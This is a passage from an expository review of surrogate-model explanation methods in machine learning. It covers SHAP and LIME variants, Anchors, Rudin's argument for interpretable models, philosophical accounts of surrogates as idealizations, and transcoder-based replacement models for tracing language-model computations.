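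When there are too many sets to try, Kernel SHAP estimates the Shapley values by fitting the formula to a sample of them. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) improves the estimate by adding products of features to the formula and converting the result back into Shapley values. In the borrower example, a formula with an ab term fits all four points exactly, and splitting that term's 0.2 equally between the features gives 0.6 and 0.2 again. PolySHAP's estimates were more accurate than Kernel SHAP's with any number of added interactions. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) gives a geometric reason why fitting the larger formula first still leads to the Shapley values. Under Kernel SHAP's weights, they define the linear formula closest to the model's outputs, and projecting the outputs onto a larger family of formulas and then onto the linear ones gives that same formula. The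 larger formula takes longer to fit, because computing time grows with the square of the number of terms.

### Two correct explanations of one prediction

A different linear fit to the same borrower gives different numbers. Suppose the analyst cares only about borrowers who share at least one problem with this one, and so gives no weight to the point a = b = 0. The formula 0.7a + 0.3b passes through all three remaining points.

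| Missed payment (a) | Low income (b) | Target model | Kernel SHAP: 0.2 + 0.6a + 0.2b | Fit without the empty point: 0.7a + 0.3b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Both explanations are correct by their own rule. The slope of 0.7 is how much lower the risk would be if this borrower had not missed a payment but still had a low income. The Shapley value of 0.6 is the missed payment's share of the 0.8 difference in risk between the borrower and the baseline. The two slopes add up to 1.0 because each includes the whole interaction, while the Shapley values split it equally. A borrower who wants to know what a clean payment record would have changed needs the 0.7, and someone dividing up responsibility for the score may prefer the 0.6.

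LIME's exponential weights give results in between. If all four points appear equally often and the squared distance is the number of features switched off, the slope for the missed payment is 0.7 − 0.2 ÷ (1 + exp(1/σ²)). This is close to 0.7 for a very narrow neighbourhood, about 0.65 for σ = 1, and close to 0.6 for a very wide neighbourhood.

The gap can be much larger. In an example from Lundberg and Lee, a patient with only a fever or only a cough has a sickness score of 5, a patient with both has a score of 2, and a patient with neither has a score of 0. For the patient with both, each symptom has a Shapley value of +1. But removing either symptom would raise the score from 2 to 5, so a fit that ignored the patient with neither would give each symptom −3. When Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide up the score, the answers agreed much better with the Shapley values than with LIME's.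 People evidently share credit in roughly this way, but the −3 still correctly describes what would happen if one symptom went away.

A fidelity score may not help an analyst choose between such explanations. Burger explained a random forest's predictions for 250 people in a census data set, using several methods to sample the perturbations. The surrogates' coefficients changed with the method, but their disagreement with the forest on new inputs did not change as much.

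### Anchors

Interactions between features also make it hard to apply a linear explanation of one case to another. In "This movie is not bad", the word "not" pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive". A reader of that explanation might expect "not" to have the same effect in "This movie is not very good", where it does the opposite. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposed replacing the list of weights with a rule. An anchor is a set of conditions that the input meets and that is almost always enough to keep the prediction the same, whatever the other features are. For the first sentence, the anchor is that both "not" and "bad" are present.

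At least 95% of the perturbations that meet the rule's conditions must get the same prediction as the original input. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, choosing whichever candidate seems to keep the prediction most reliably. It runs the target model on more perturbations until it can identify the best candidate with enough statistical confidence. Among rules that meet the 95% requirement, the method gives priority to those that apply to more inputs. In the borrower example, if the bank refuses anyone with a risk above 0.5, "has missed a payment" is an anchor for the refusal, because borrowers who have missed a payment have a risk of at least 0.7 whatever their income.

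Unlike a linear explanation, an anchor includes the conditions under which it applies. For a model of Lending Club loans, one anchor was that a credit score of 649 or less leads to the prediction "bad loan". A borrower with a score of 700 can see that this rule does not apply, but learns nothing from it about their own prediction. Inputs near a decision boundary may also need long rules that cover few other cases. Anchors do not rank features by importance.

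### What LIME's coefficients measure

LIME treats tables of numbers differently from texts and images. By default, it divides each feature's values into four bins that hold equal numbers of training examples. The simplified feature is 1 if a perturbation falls into the same bin as the original input and 0 otherwise. An explanation might therefore be that an income between £22,000 and £30,000 raises the predicted risk. To make a perturbation, LIME picks a bin at random for each feature and then a value inside the bin.

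*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives what a slightly simplified version of this procedure converges to when the target model is linear. Each coefficient is proportional to the target's slope for that feature, so features with no effect get zero. But the constant of proportionality differs between features and depends on the neighbourhood's width. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further features that had no effect, one choice of width gave coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two features matter equally. Reducing the width from 1 to 0.53 removed the second feature from the explanation. The surrogate's prediction for the explained input was also generally wrong, and adding perturbations would not remove the error.

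In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg analysed a version very close to the default software and allowed almost any target model. When the neighbourhood is wide and there are p bins, the coefficient of a feature approaches

p ÷ (p − 1) × (average output with the feature in the input's bin − average output overall)

The coefficient compares averages, so it can differ a good deal from a slope. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10 and the target's output equals the feature's value, so the slope is 1 everywhere. With four bins, an input at 1 falls into the bin from 0 to 5, where the average output is 2.5. The overall average is 0, so the coefficient is 4/3 × 2.5, or about 3.3. For an input at −1, it is about −3.3. With five bins, both inputs fall into the middle bin, from −2 to 2, and both coefficients are zero. When Garreau and von Luxburg went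 from four bins to five on a linear model with ten features, every coefficient dropped to nearly zero.

Inputs that fall in the same bin for every feature also get the same explanation, apart from random noise, even if the model treats them differently. Nearly identical inputs can get quite different explanations if they fall on opposite sides of a bin's edge.

Tabular LIME's default settings are not very local either. In Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for the weights, a perturbation that falls in a different bin from the input on every feature still has about half the weight of one that matches it on all of them. They nevertheless recommend a wide neighbourhood, because coefficients can vanish or change sign in narrow ones. Users who follow this advice get more dependable coefficients, but those coefficients describe the model's behaviour over much of its range. The main mathematical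 argument for local surrogates, that a smooth surface is nearly flat over a small region, then hardly applies.

Some of their results are more favourable. LIME gives a coefficient of zero to features that the model ignores, even when the model is non-linear. Its explanation of a sum of models is the sum of the models' explanations, so its explanation of an ensemble that averages several models is the average of their explanations. A small change to the target model changes the explanation only slightly.

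Other work extended the analysis from tables to text and images. Mardaoui and Garreau found in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) that LIME's explanations of texts are meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) links LIME to integrated gradients, a method that needs access to the network and sums the slopes of its output along a path from a blank image to the real one. If the target model is smooth, LIME's coefficient for a patch is close to the sum of the integrated gradients over the patch's pixels.

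### Replacing the linear fit

If the target model is curved near the input, a curved surrogate should match it better than a linear one. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) introduces HF-LIME, which builds its surrogate from hinge functions. These are zero up to a threshold and then rise in a straight line, so the surrogate can show, for example, that debt has no effect on risk below £5,000 and a steady effect above it. HF-LIME also draws its perturbations directly from a ball around the input, whereas LIME draws them from the whole range of the data and gives distant ones less weight.

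Shrestha and colleagues tested HF-LIME on five data sets, with three kinds of target model and six neighbourhood widths. Its average error was 64.8% lower than LIME's. They also tested LEMON, an earlier method that samples from a ball but keeps the linear formula, and its error was 47% lower than LIME's. Better sampling thus accounted for almost three-quarters of the improvement. The test points came from the same kind of ball, which favoured HF-LIME and LEMON over LIME. The hinges usually reduced the error further, but for the neural network trained on breast-cancer data, LEMON had the lower error at LIME's default width (0.228 against HF-LIME's 0.287).

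*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, from March 2026, uses a tree with soft splits, similar to Frosst and Hinton's. The method grows an ordinary decision tree on the perturbations, converts it into a small neural network and refines it by gradient descent. The target models were networks with four hidden layers. The scores are R-squared on perturbations around the inputs being explained.

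| Data set | Linear formula | Ordinary tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The linear formula scores below 0.6 on six of the eight data sets, so the target networks were far from linear in the neighbourhoods the experiment used. The neural tree scores higher on all six. On Ames Housing, however, the linear formula scores higher than both trees, probably because the network is close to linear there.

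Neural trees also give less consistent explanations. The paper measures stability by repeating the explanation with new random perturbations and comparing the lists of feature weights. A score of 1 means that the weights are in the same proportions. On Digits, stability was 0.980 for the linear formula and 0.816 for the neural tree, although on half of the data sets it was at least 0.99 for both. The paper argues that the variation is acceptable because it raises the chance of finding a more faithful explanation. That may help a researcher who runs the method many times, but it would not help a loan applicant who receives a single explanation.

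A third approach is to search for a short formula of any shape. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) provides software for SLIME, which uses an evolutionary search to find formulas that balance accuracy against length. SLIME fits them to real examples near the input as well as to random perturbations. Tan and colleagues compared SLIME with LIME on neural networks trained on eight tabular data sets, and SLIME matched the networks better on every measure they used. As with HF-LIME, some of the gain may come from the different choice of points. A short formula can also show an interaction explicitly. For the borrower with two problems, the search could return 0.2 + 0.5a + 0.1b + 0.2ab, from which a reader could work out both the 0.6 and the 0.7.

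## The view that surrogates should give way to interpretable models

A bank that could predict defaults just as well with a short formula would have no reason to run a neural network and then fit the formula to it. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that many organisations are in this position. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which a journal published in 2019, built an argument against surrogates on three premises:

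1. A surrogate that agreed with its target model on every input could do the target's job, so nobody would need the target.
2. A surrogate that disagrees with its target on some inputs is wrong about the target there, which makes all its explanations hard to trust.
3. In many high-stakes tasks, an interpretable model predicts as accurately as a complex one.

Rudin concludes that courts, hospitals and lenders should use an interpretable model, which needs no surrogate because people can read what it computes. She and her colleagues state this as a principle in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), but qualify it with "if possible".

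### Rudin's examples

Her main example is recidivism, which here means a new arrest after release from jail or prison. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial risk score with more than 130 inputs, in decisions about bail and parole, and its formula is a trade secret. Rudin compares it with a rule list that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
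- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, the list and COMPAS wrongly predicted arrests at similar rates and missed arrests at similar rates. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

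With λ at 0.01, CORELS keeps a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Unlike ordinary tree-growing programs, it proves that no other list has a lower total. It took less than a minute on these data.

A short rule list also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). The rule list uses only three facts (age, sex and prior offences), so the chance is about 3%. Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS forms have sometimes decided whether people got bail.

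COMPAS is an odd test of this argument, however, because experts designed it by hand, and Rudin herself notes that people could probably understand it if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows only that courts gain no accuracy from a secret formula. To argue that they would also gain none from a neural network, Rudin relies on other studies, in which standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predicted recidivism about equally well.

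Rudin's evidence from credit scoring is more direct. In 2018 the American company FICO ran a competition that required entrants to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it. Her team instead submitted an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature. It won a prize, and she reports that interpretable and opaque models performed equally well on the competition's data.

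Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included cable accounts from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Reading the models exposed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how the records came about. Correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did, a benefit that comparisons on fixed data sets don't measure.

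### Why simple and accurate models might be common

Rudin's general reason for expecting such results is that a data set rarely has one clearly best model. She calls the group of models that come close to the best accuracy the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. With 1,000 test cases, for example, a measured accuracy of 85% is uncertain by about two points either way, and many quite different models may fall within that margin. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. This is a reason to search for one, though the search may fail. Rudin suspects that large Rashomon sets are common, because very different algorithms often score about the same.

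Models in the same Rashomon set can disagree about individuals. A bank that replaces its network with an equally accurate rule list will therefore approve some applicants the network would have refused and refuse others it would have approved. The bank will make about as many mistakes as before, but they will affect different people.

### Whether a surrogate has to be wrong

The premise about perfect agreement holds for global surrogates. If six rules reproduce every output of a network, as happened on the artificial graph problem described earlier, the owner may as well use the rules. The dilemma does not always apply to local surrogates. The trees of unlimited depth in *LIMEtree* matched their target perfectly around one image, but that did not make them a substitute for it on other images.

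The premise also assumes that the person who wants an explanation can choose the model. A bank can follow Rudin's advice and switch to an interpretable model, but the new model would not explain why the old one refused an applicant last week. Similarly, a journalist investigating a vendor's secret system needs an explanation of that system, which a better model would not provide.

Rudin argues that nobody can rely on a surrogate with 90% fidelity, because a tenth of its explanations are wrong. Anyone who can run both the surrogate and the original model on a case can see whether they agree, and can withhold the explanation if they don't. Explanations are harder to check when the models agree, because the two may still reach the same prediction for different reasons.

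Rudin's example is an investigation of COMPAS by ProPublica, an American news organisation. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But race is correlated with both, and COMPAS seems to be non-linear. The race term in a linear surrogate could therefore compensate for the surrogate's poor fit, even if COMPAS never used race. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

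She adds that an accurate explanation can still leave out too much. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network, looked almost the same for one photograph of a dog whether they were made to explain why it might be a Siberian husky or a flute. The maps showed which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

### Accuracy on tabular data

Rudin makes her claim about accuracy mainly for tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is a feature with a clear meaning, such as age or income. Older work by the statistician David Hand supports her. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites his finding that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of data sets. Suppose that always guessing the most common class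 is wrong 40% of the time and the best complex model is wrong 20% of the time. A simple model that achieved 90% of that improvement would be wrong 22% of the time. A small clinic might not notice the difference, but a lender with 100,000 applicants would make 2,000 more mistakes.

One of the strongest results for simple rules comes from bail decisions. In a study described by the philosopher Andrés Páez, Jung and colleagues (2017) used records of 165,000 cases to build a checklist from two features, the defendant's age and any earlier failure to appear in court. Decisions based on the checklist were about as good as those from random forests that used 64 features. The same method was competitive with opaque models in 22 other areas.

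More recent comparisons show that the gap varies a good deal by task. *XNNTab* (2025) compared three complex models (a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network) with logistic regression and decision trees on seven data sets, using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight. The better of the two simple models scored 0.015 to 0.042 below the best complex one on five of the data sets, and 0.098 and 0.190 below it on the other two. The paper's own model, a neural network designed to have readable internal features (an approach covered in the next section), came within 0.02 of the best complex model on six of the seven data sets. A poor score for a tree or a linear formula therefore does not rule out every kind of interpretable model.

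The choice between simple models can matter even more. On one of the seven data sets, the decision tree scored 0.932 and the logistic regression 0.358. An analyst who had tried only the regression would have concluded that the task needed a complex model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real data sets. For predicting numbers, the explainable boosting machine and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were usually the best. For predicting categories, there was no stable ranking, and a data set's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best. Analysts therefore have to try several, and in their tests Billa and colleagues found that the methods that optimize most heavily for small models take much longer to train.

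Other studies also give mixed results on whether interpretable models are less accurate. According to *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), an earlier comparison on 16 tasks in drug research found that opaque ensembles were more accurate than interpretable models, but by a limited margin. A study of real policy problems found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Billa and colleagues cite Kruschel and colleagues' comparison of additive models as strong evidence against a general trade-off.

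Interactions between features explain some of the variation. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially when the data set is small, but do worse when the outcome depends on many features acting together. An extreme case is an output that is 1 when an odd number of three switches are on. Knowing the positions of one or two switches does not help predict the output, so a model that adds up the effects of single switches and pairs can do no better than predict 0.5. A decision tree with eight leaves solves the problem exactly, but with 20 switches it would need 2²⁰ leaves, about a million. Real data are rarely this extreme. However, the paper also reports that gradient-boosted trees, an opaque ensemble, generally beat neural networks on tables, so an interpretable model that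 matches a neural network may still be less accurate than the best available model.

Rudin's premise therefore holds for many tabular datasets but not all, and often the only way to find out whether it holds is to test several interpretable models on the task. Rudin proposed two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stronger would ban opaque models wherever an interpretable one performs equally well, and the weaker would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurately interpretable methods do the same job. The weaker rule fits the evidence better because it would show the difference in accuracy in each case and let a regulator or buyer judge whether the extra accuracy is worth the loss of interpretability.

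Some critics would accept that loss. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* (2021) says that interpretable models cannot adequately represent many real problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin would reply that a good average on past data can hide a flaw. She mentions a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of machine rather than anything about the patient's lungs. A hospital with different equipment could not rely on that network's test scores.

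Another objection is that interpretable models need explaining too. *No silver bullet* (2023) argues that reasons read directly from a decision tree can include conditions that made no difference. Suppose a tree first splits applicants by whether they have missed a payment, then refuses anyone who earns under £30,000 on either branch. An applicant who missed a payment and earns £25,000 would see both facts on the path to the refusal, although income alone decided it. An algorithm can quickly remove such unnecessary conditions, and the result is exact because the algorithm works from the model itself. The objection shows that looking at an interpretable model is not always enough to understand its decisions, but it does not weaken Rudin's case against surrogates.

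### Images, language and agents

In photographs, recordings and free text, a single input value, such as the brightness of one pixel, means little by itself, so a short list of rules about input values would be neither accurate nor informative. *Transparent AI* (2025) predicts larger accuracy gaps in tasks with very many inputs or subtle patterns. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a major advantage in computer vision, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into the network.

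Her example is a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble stored examples from that species. A weighted sum of the similarities determines the label, so the comparisons are part of the calculation rather than an explanation added afterwards. Such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. But the comparisons take place in a layer at the end of an otherwise ordinary deep network, so a reader can see that two heads were rated as similar without knowing what the similarity was based on.

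No interpretable model comes close to matching the large networks that translate, write programs or, as agents, carry out long tasks with software. Nobody can therefore follow the advice to use an interpretable model instead for these tasks. People can either explain the network imperfectly, with a surrogate or by studying its internals, or leave it unexplained.

### Surrogates as idealizations

Some philosophers of science argue that a surrogate can be wrong about its target and still explain it. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) accepts that surrogates compute something different from their targets and sometimes disagree with them. He argues that surrogates can still give people a significant degree of understanding, because successful scientific models often have the same faults.

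The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its amount and temperature. It assumes that the molecules take up almost no space and do not attract one another, which is not true of any real gas. At low pressure and high temperature the errors are tiny, and a student who learns the law understands something about gases. Biologists use a less realistic model to explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours. It assumes an infinite population that reproduces without sex. These assumptions remove the effects of chance and genetic mixing, which matter in real bats, so that the long-run benefit of returning favours is clear.

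Scientists call such deliberate falsehoods idealizations. Fleisher says useful ones simplify the subject, mark what makes no difference, and direct attention to one pattern among many. He says LIME does all three by using short formulas, greying out unimportant parts of an image, and focusing on small changes to the input. An applicant usually cares more about how a slightly higher income would change the result than about how the model would treat a completely different person.

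The comparison is weakest where LIME is supposed to show which features make no difference. The gas law sets the forces between molecules to zero because physicists know they are negligible under the right conditions. LIME can give a coefficient of zero to a feature that matters, as it did in Garreau and von Luxburg's experiment when the neighbourhood became narrower, and a user could wrongly conclude that the feature is irrelevant.

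Fleisher concedes that successful uses of these methods may be rare at present. LIME and SHAP (the family that includes Kernel SHAP) often disagree, and some explanation methods are easy to manipulate. He claims only that surrogates can in principle give understanding. He also agrees that people have strong reason to use an interpretable model when it is about as accurate as a complex one. He therefore disagrees with Rudin mostly about tasks for which no such model exists.

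### Surrogates as toy models

Páez (2024), in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, also defends simple surrogates, but he doesn't think they are idealizations in either of the usual senses. Physicists make Galilean idealizations when an accurate calculation is too hard, hoping to restore the missing details later. Restoring all the details to a surrogate would only reproduce the target model. An Aristotelian idealization keeps only the factors that produced the result. Páez argues that we can't assume surrogates do this, because many equally good ones exist for the same target, and they rely on different features. If one decision tree uses age and another uses job history, they can't both have isolated the factors that produced the result.

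Rudin expects that a simple model can replace the target because there are many good models. Páez concludes from the same abundance that a surrogate should be judged as a tool, not by its resemblance to the target. He compares small trees and rule lists to toy models in science, which are extremely simple but still useful for thinking about a complicated subject. In his view, a person understands a target model if they can use it, predict how it would respond to changes, and get a different result from it. For a surrogate to provide this understanding, he argues, it must approximate the target's performance reasonably well, and tests with its intended users must show that they can interpret it.

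One of his examples meets the second condition. Bastani and colleagues (2017) extracted a decision tree from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk. They asked people what would change a prediction and which groups were at high risk, and people answered the questions about high-risk groups better with the tree than with a rule list. His other two examples, the bail checklist and a rule list for predicting strokes, were trained on real cases rather than a target model's outputs, and both came close to the accuracy of complex models. They are interpretable models of the kind Rudin recommends, so they support her case at least as well as his.

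His account also allows a surrogate to be useful for the wrong reasons. If applicants reduce their debts based on a surrogate tree, and most of those who do so get their loans, the tree has worked as a tool. The target model might still respond only to income, which tends to be higher among people who can pay off their debts. Tests of whether people can use a surrogate therefore have to include cases where the usual correlations between features don't hold.

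### Telling an idealization from a deception

The defence needs a way to separate useful falsehoods from harmful ones. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives a harmful example from the Netherlands. To save computing time, a public health institute's model of nitrogen pollution assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The assumption shifted too much of the blame from roads to farms, and the institute later removed it. Like the gas law, it was a simplification, but it distorted what people wanted the model to measure.

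Sullivan's test has four stages. The developers of an explanation method must:

1. state what the explanation is for
2. justify the kind of simplification they use for that purpose
3. turn the justification into a rule that someone can check
4. make sure that users understand the explanation's purpose and limits

If any stage fails, or two of them don't fit together, the explanation risks being deceptive.

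For the third stage she considers several rules. One requires the surrogate to give the same output as the target on every input. LIME and SHAP fail it, and it also doesn't test which features the surrogate relies on. Another rule, elimination, requires the target's decision to stay the same when the features that are irrelevant according to the surrogate are removed. For example, a bank refuses anyone with a risk above 0.5, and the borrower from the previous section has both a missed payment and a low income. An explanation that names only the missed payment passes, because the risk is still 0.7 without the low income. One that names only the low income fails, because without the missed payment the risk drops to 0.3 and the bank would approve the loan.

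Sullivan knew of no experiment testing whether LIME and SHAP satisfy elimination, but she doubts that they do so reliably, since other researchers have built models in ways that hide the most important feature from both methods. A weaker version of the rule requires only that the decision stay the same with high probability. Anchors come close to meeting this version by design because of their 95% requirement. Sullivan thinks that a probable reason may be good enough for a developer looking for bugs, but a person affected by a decision may want the actual reason.

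An explanation's purpose also determines what it may leave out. If a model refused someone a loan mainly because of their sex, advice to pay off a debt could still help them get the next one. Sullivan accepts such advice as long as nobody presents it as the reason for the refusal. Without a warning that the debt was not the main reason, the advice would conceal discrimination.

The gas law works as an idealization largely because the people who use it know where it fails. Readers of a surrogate similarly need to know which inputs it covers, how often it agrees with the target for people like them, and whether a feature is missing because it had no effect or because the analyst allowed only five terms. A single fidelity score does not provide this information, since a high average can hide failure on a small group. Developers can collect it more easily than physicists can, because they can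 run the target model on as many new inputs as they like.

Sullivan suggests that developers could also use several imperfect methods together, as chemists use incompatible models of the same bond. She warns that this may suit an engineer auditing a model better than a member of the public, who may find conflicting explanations confusing. Rudin's proposal to call surrogates summaries of predictions would give the public part of the warning they need, because the term "summary" does not imply that a surrogate gives the reason for a decision.

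Even a clearly labelled idealization may not be enough for people who have been denied a loan, a job or their freedom. Fleisher holds that they are entitled to the moral reasons for their treatment, and that these reasons must be true. If a bank relies on a surrogate to tell an applicant that a low income led to the refusal when something else did, it has wronged the applicant, even though the surrogate may have helped the bank's engineers understand the model.

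## The view that the surrogate belongs inside the network

Trees, rule lists and linear formulas replace the whole target model. Some researchers instead leave most of a network in place and replace only the parts that people find hardest to read. Each substitute receives the same inputs as the original part and learns to produce the same outputs, so the network keeps its layers in their original order.

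A surrogate inside the network lets a reader follow the steps between input and output. Suppose a language model, a network that continues text, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The network may have inferred Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas, or it may have learned a direct link between Dallas and Austin during training. A surrogate fitted only to the answers cannot distinguish these explanations, because both lead to the same answer. A surrogate inside the network has an intermediate state after every layer, where a reader can look for a representation of Texas. Researchers can also test what they find there by altering it in the original network and checking whether the answer changes. LIME and TREPAN do not allow this test, because LIME's coefficients and TREPAN's splits do not correspond to anything inside the target model.

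The approach also applies to large language models, for which the other three views are of little use, but only people with the network's weights can use it.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one token at a time. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer takes this list as input and adds its output to it. Attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each token separately and contain ordinary neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a probability for every possible next token.

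The obvious way to read an MLP layer is to find out what each neuron responds to. But neurons in language models are often polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions to hold them. ("Feature" here means a property of the text that the network represents, such as being in French or mentioning a dog, and not an input such as income.)

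A network can store two features in a single number. Let a = 1 if a text mentions a dog and b = 1 if it is in French, and let the network store only h = a − b. A positive h means the text mentions a dog, and a negative h means it is in French. The scheme fails only for French texts that mention a dog, because the two values cancel out. If each property occurs independently in 1% of texts, this happens once in 10,000 texts. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a nonlinear readout can recover two such features almost perfectly when both are rare, whereas any linear readout leaves at least half of the variation in each unexplained.

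Superposition lets a network store more features, but it also makes h respond to both dogs and French. Shi and colleagues add that neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition, if the network's features lie along combinations of neurons rather than single neurons. In either case, interpreting the network requires better units than individual neurons.

### The cross-layer transcoder

A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer. It has many more units than the layer has neurons, but only a few are active for any one token. With so many units, each can specialise, and many respond to something recognisable. Researchers call these units features too, because they hope the units match the properties the network represents.

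A per-layer transcoder replaces one MLP layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

1. At layer ℓ, an encoder multiplies the residual stream xℓ by a matrix of learned weights. A function called JumpReLU then sets every result below a threshold to zero and leaves the larger ones unchanged. This gives the activations of the layer's features: aℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ xℓ).
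2. Each active feature has a decoder for its own layer and one for every later layer. A decoder is a fixed pattern of numbers, which the transcoder multiplies by the feature's activation.
3. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ is the sum of everything that features at layer ℓ and earlier layers send there: ŷℓ = Σₖ≤ℓ W_dec,k→ℓ aₖ.

Training adjusts the encoders and decoders to minimise the sum of two losses. With yℓ for the true MLP output, they are

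reconstruction loss = Σℓ ‖ŷℓ − yℓ‖²

sparsity loss = λ Σℓ Σᵢ tanh(c × ‖W_dec,i‖ × aᵢ)

The designers set λ and c. The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1; tanh(3) is already 0.995. Once a feature is clearly active, making it stronger adds almost nothing to the penalty, but activating another feature adds up to λ. The penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features. The factor ‖W_dec,i‖ is the size of a feature's decoder weights. Without it, training could avoid the penalty by making every activation tiny and all the decoder weights huge.

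Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. The largest one for the research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active for an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on average, and an error of 21.7%. Training takes a lot of computation. They estimate that a transcoder with 5 million features for an open model with 9 billion weights would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip.

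The reason for the cross-layer design is that successive MLP layers often repeat and amplify the same information. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in the first layer. The resulting explanation is easier to follow but can skip steps that the original network takes.

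### Full and local replacement models

A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of the MLP layers. In the full version, the transcoder produces every MLP output, while the attention layers run as usual. Each layer then receives slightly inaccurate inputs from the layers before it, so errors can grow on the way to the output. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes a full replacement model for a network that generates images.

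The full replacement model of the 18-layer network chose the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues sampled these prompts at random from the Pile, a large public collection of text, excluding its books, and kept only those where the original network predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This removed easy tokens, such as the second half of a common phrase, on which the two models would have agreed more often. A language model chooses among thousands of tokens, so 50% is far above chance, but the surrogate still gave a different answer from the model it was supposed to explain on half of these prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still reports about 50% for complete replacement.

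To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original network on the prompt and record three things:

- its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one
- the factors by which the network rescales the residual stream before its layers
- the gap between each MLP output and the transcoder's estimate of it

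For a given prompt, the local model holds the attention patterns and scaling factors fixed and adds the transcoders' errors back as constants. If an MLP outputs 5.0 and the transcoder estimates 4.6, the local model adds 0.4. Its activations and output then match the original model's exactly on that prompt.

The exact match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the explanation is right. An untrained transcoder would match just as well, with larger constants. The match can also fail when the prompt changes. Suppose a change raises the MLP's output to 7.0 but the transcoder's estimate only to 6.1. The local model adds its constant of 0.4 and gives 6.5 instead of 7.0. The local model is therefore a local surrogate in the same sense as LIME's linear formula, except that it has internal steps.

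### Following one answer through a graph

An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model gets from the prompt to the next token. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the possible outputs and the errors that the transcoder left. An edge from one feature to another has the value

edge = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two

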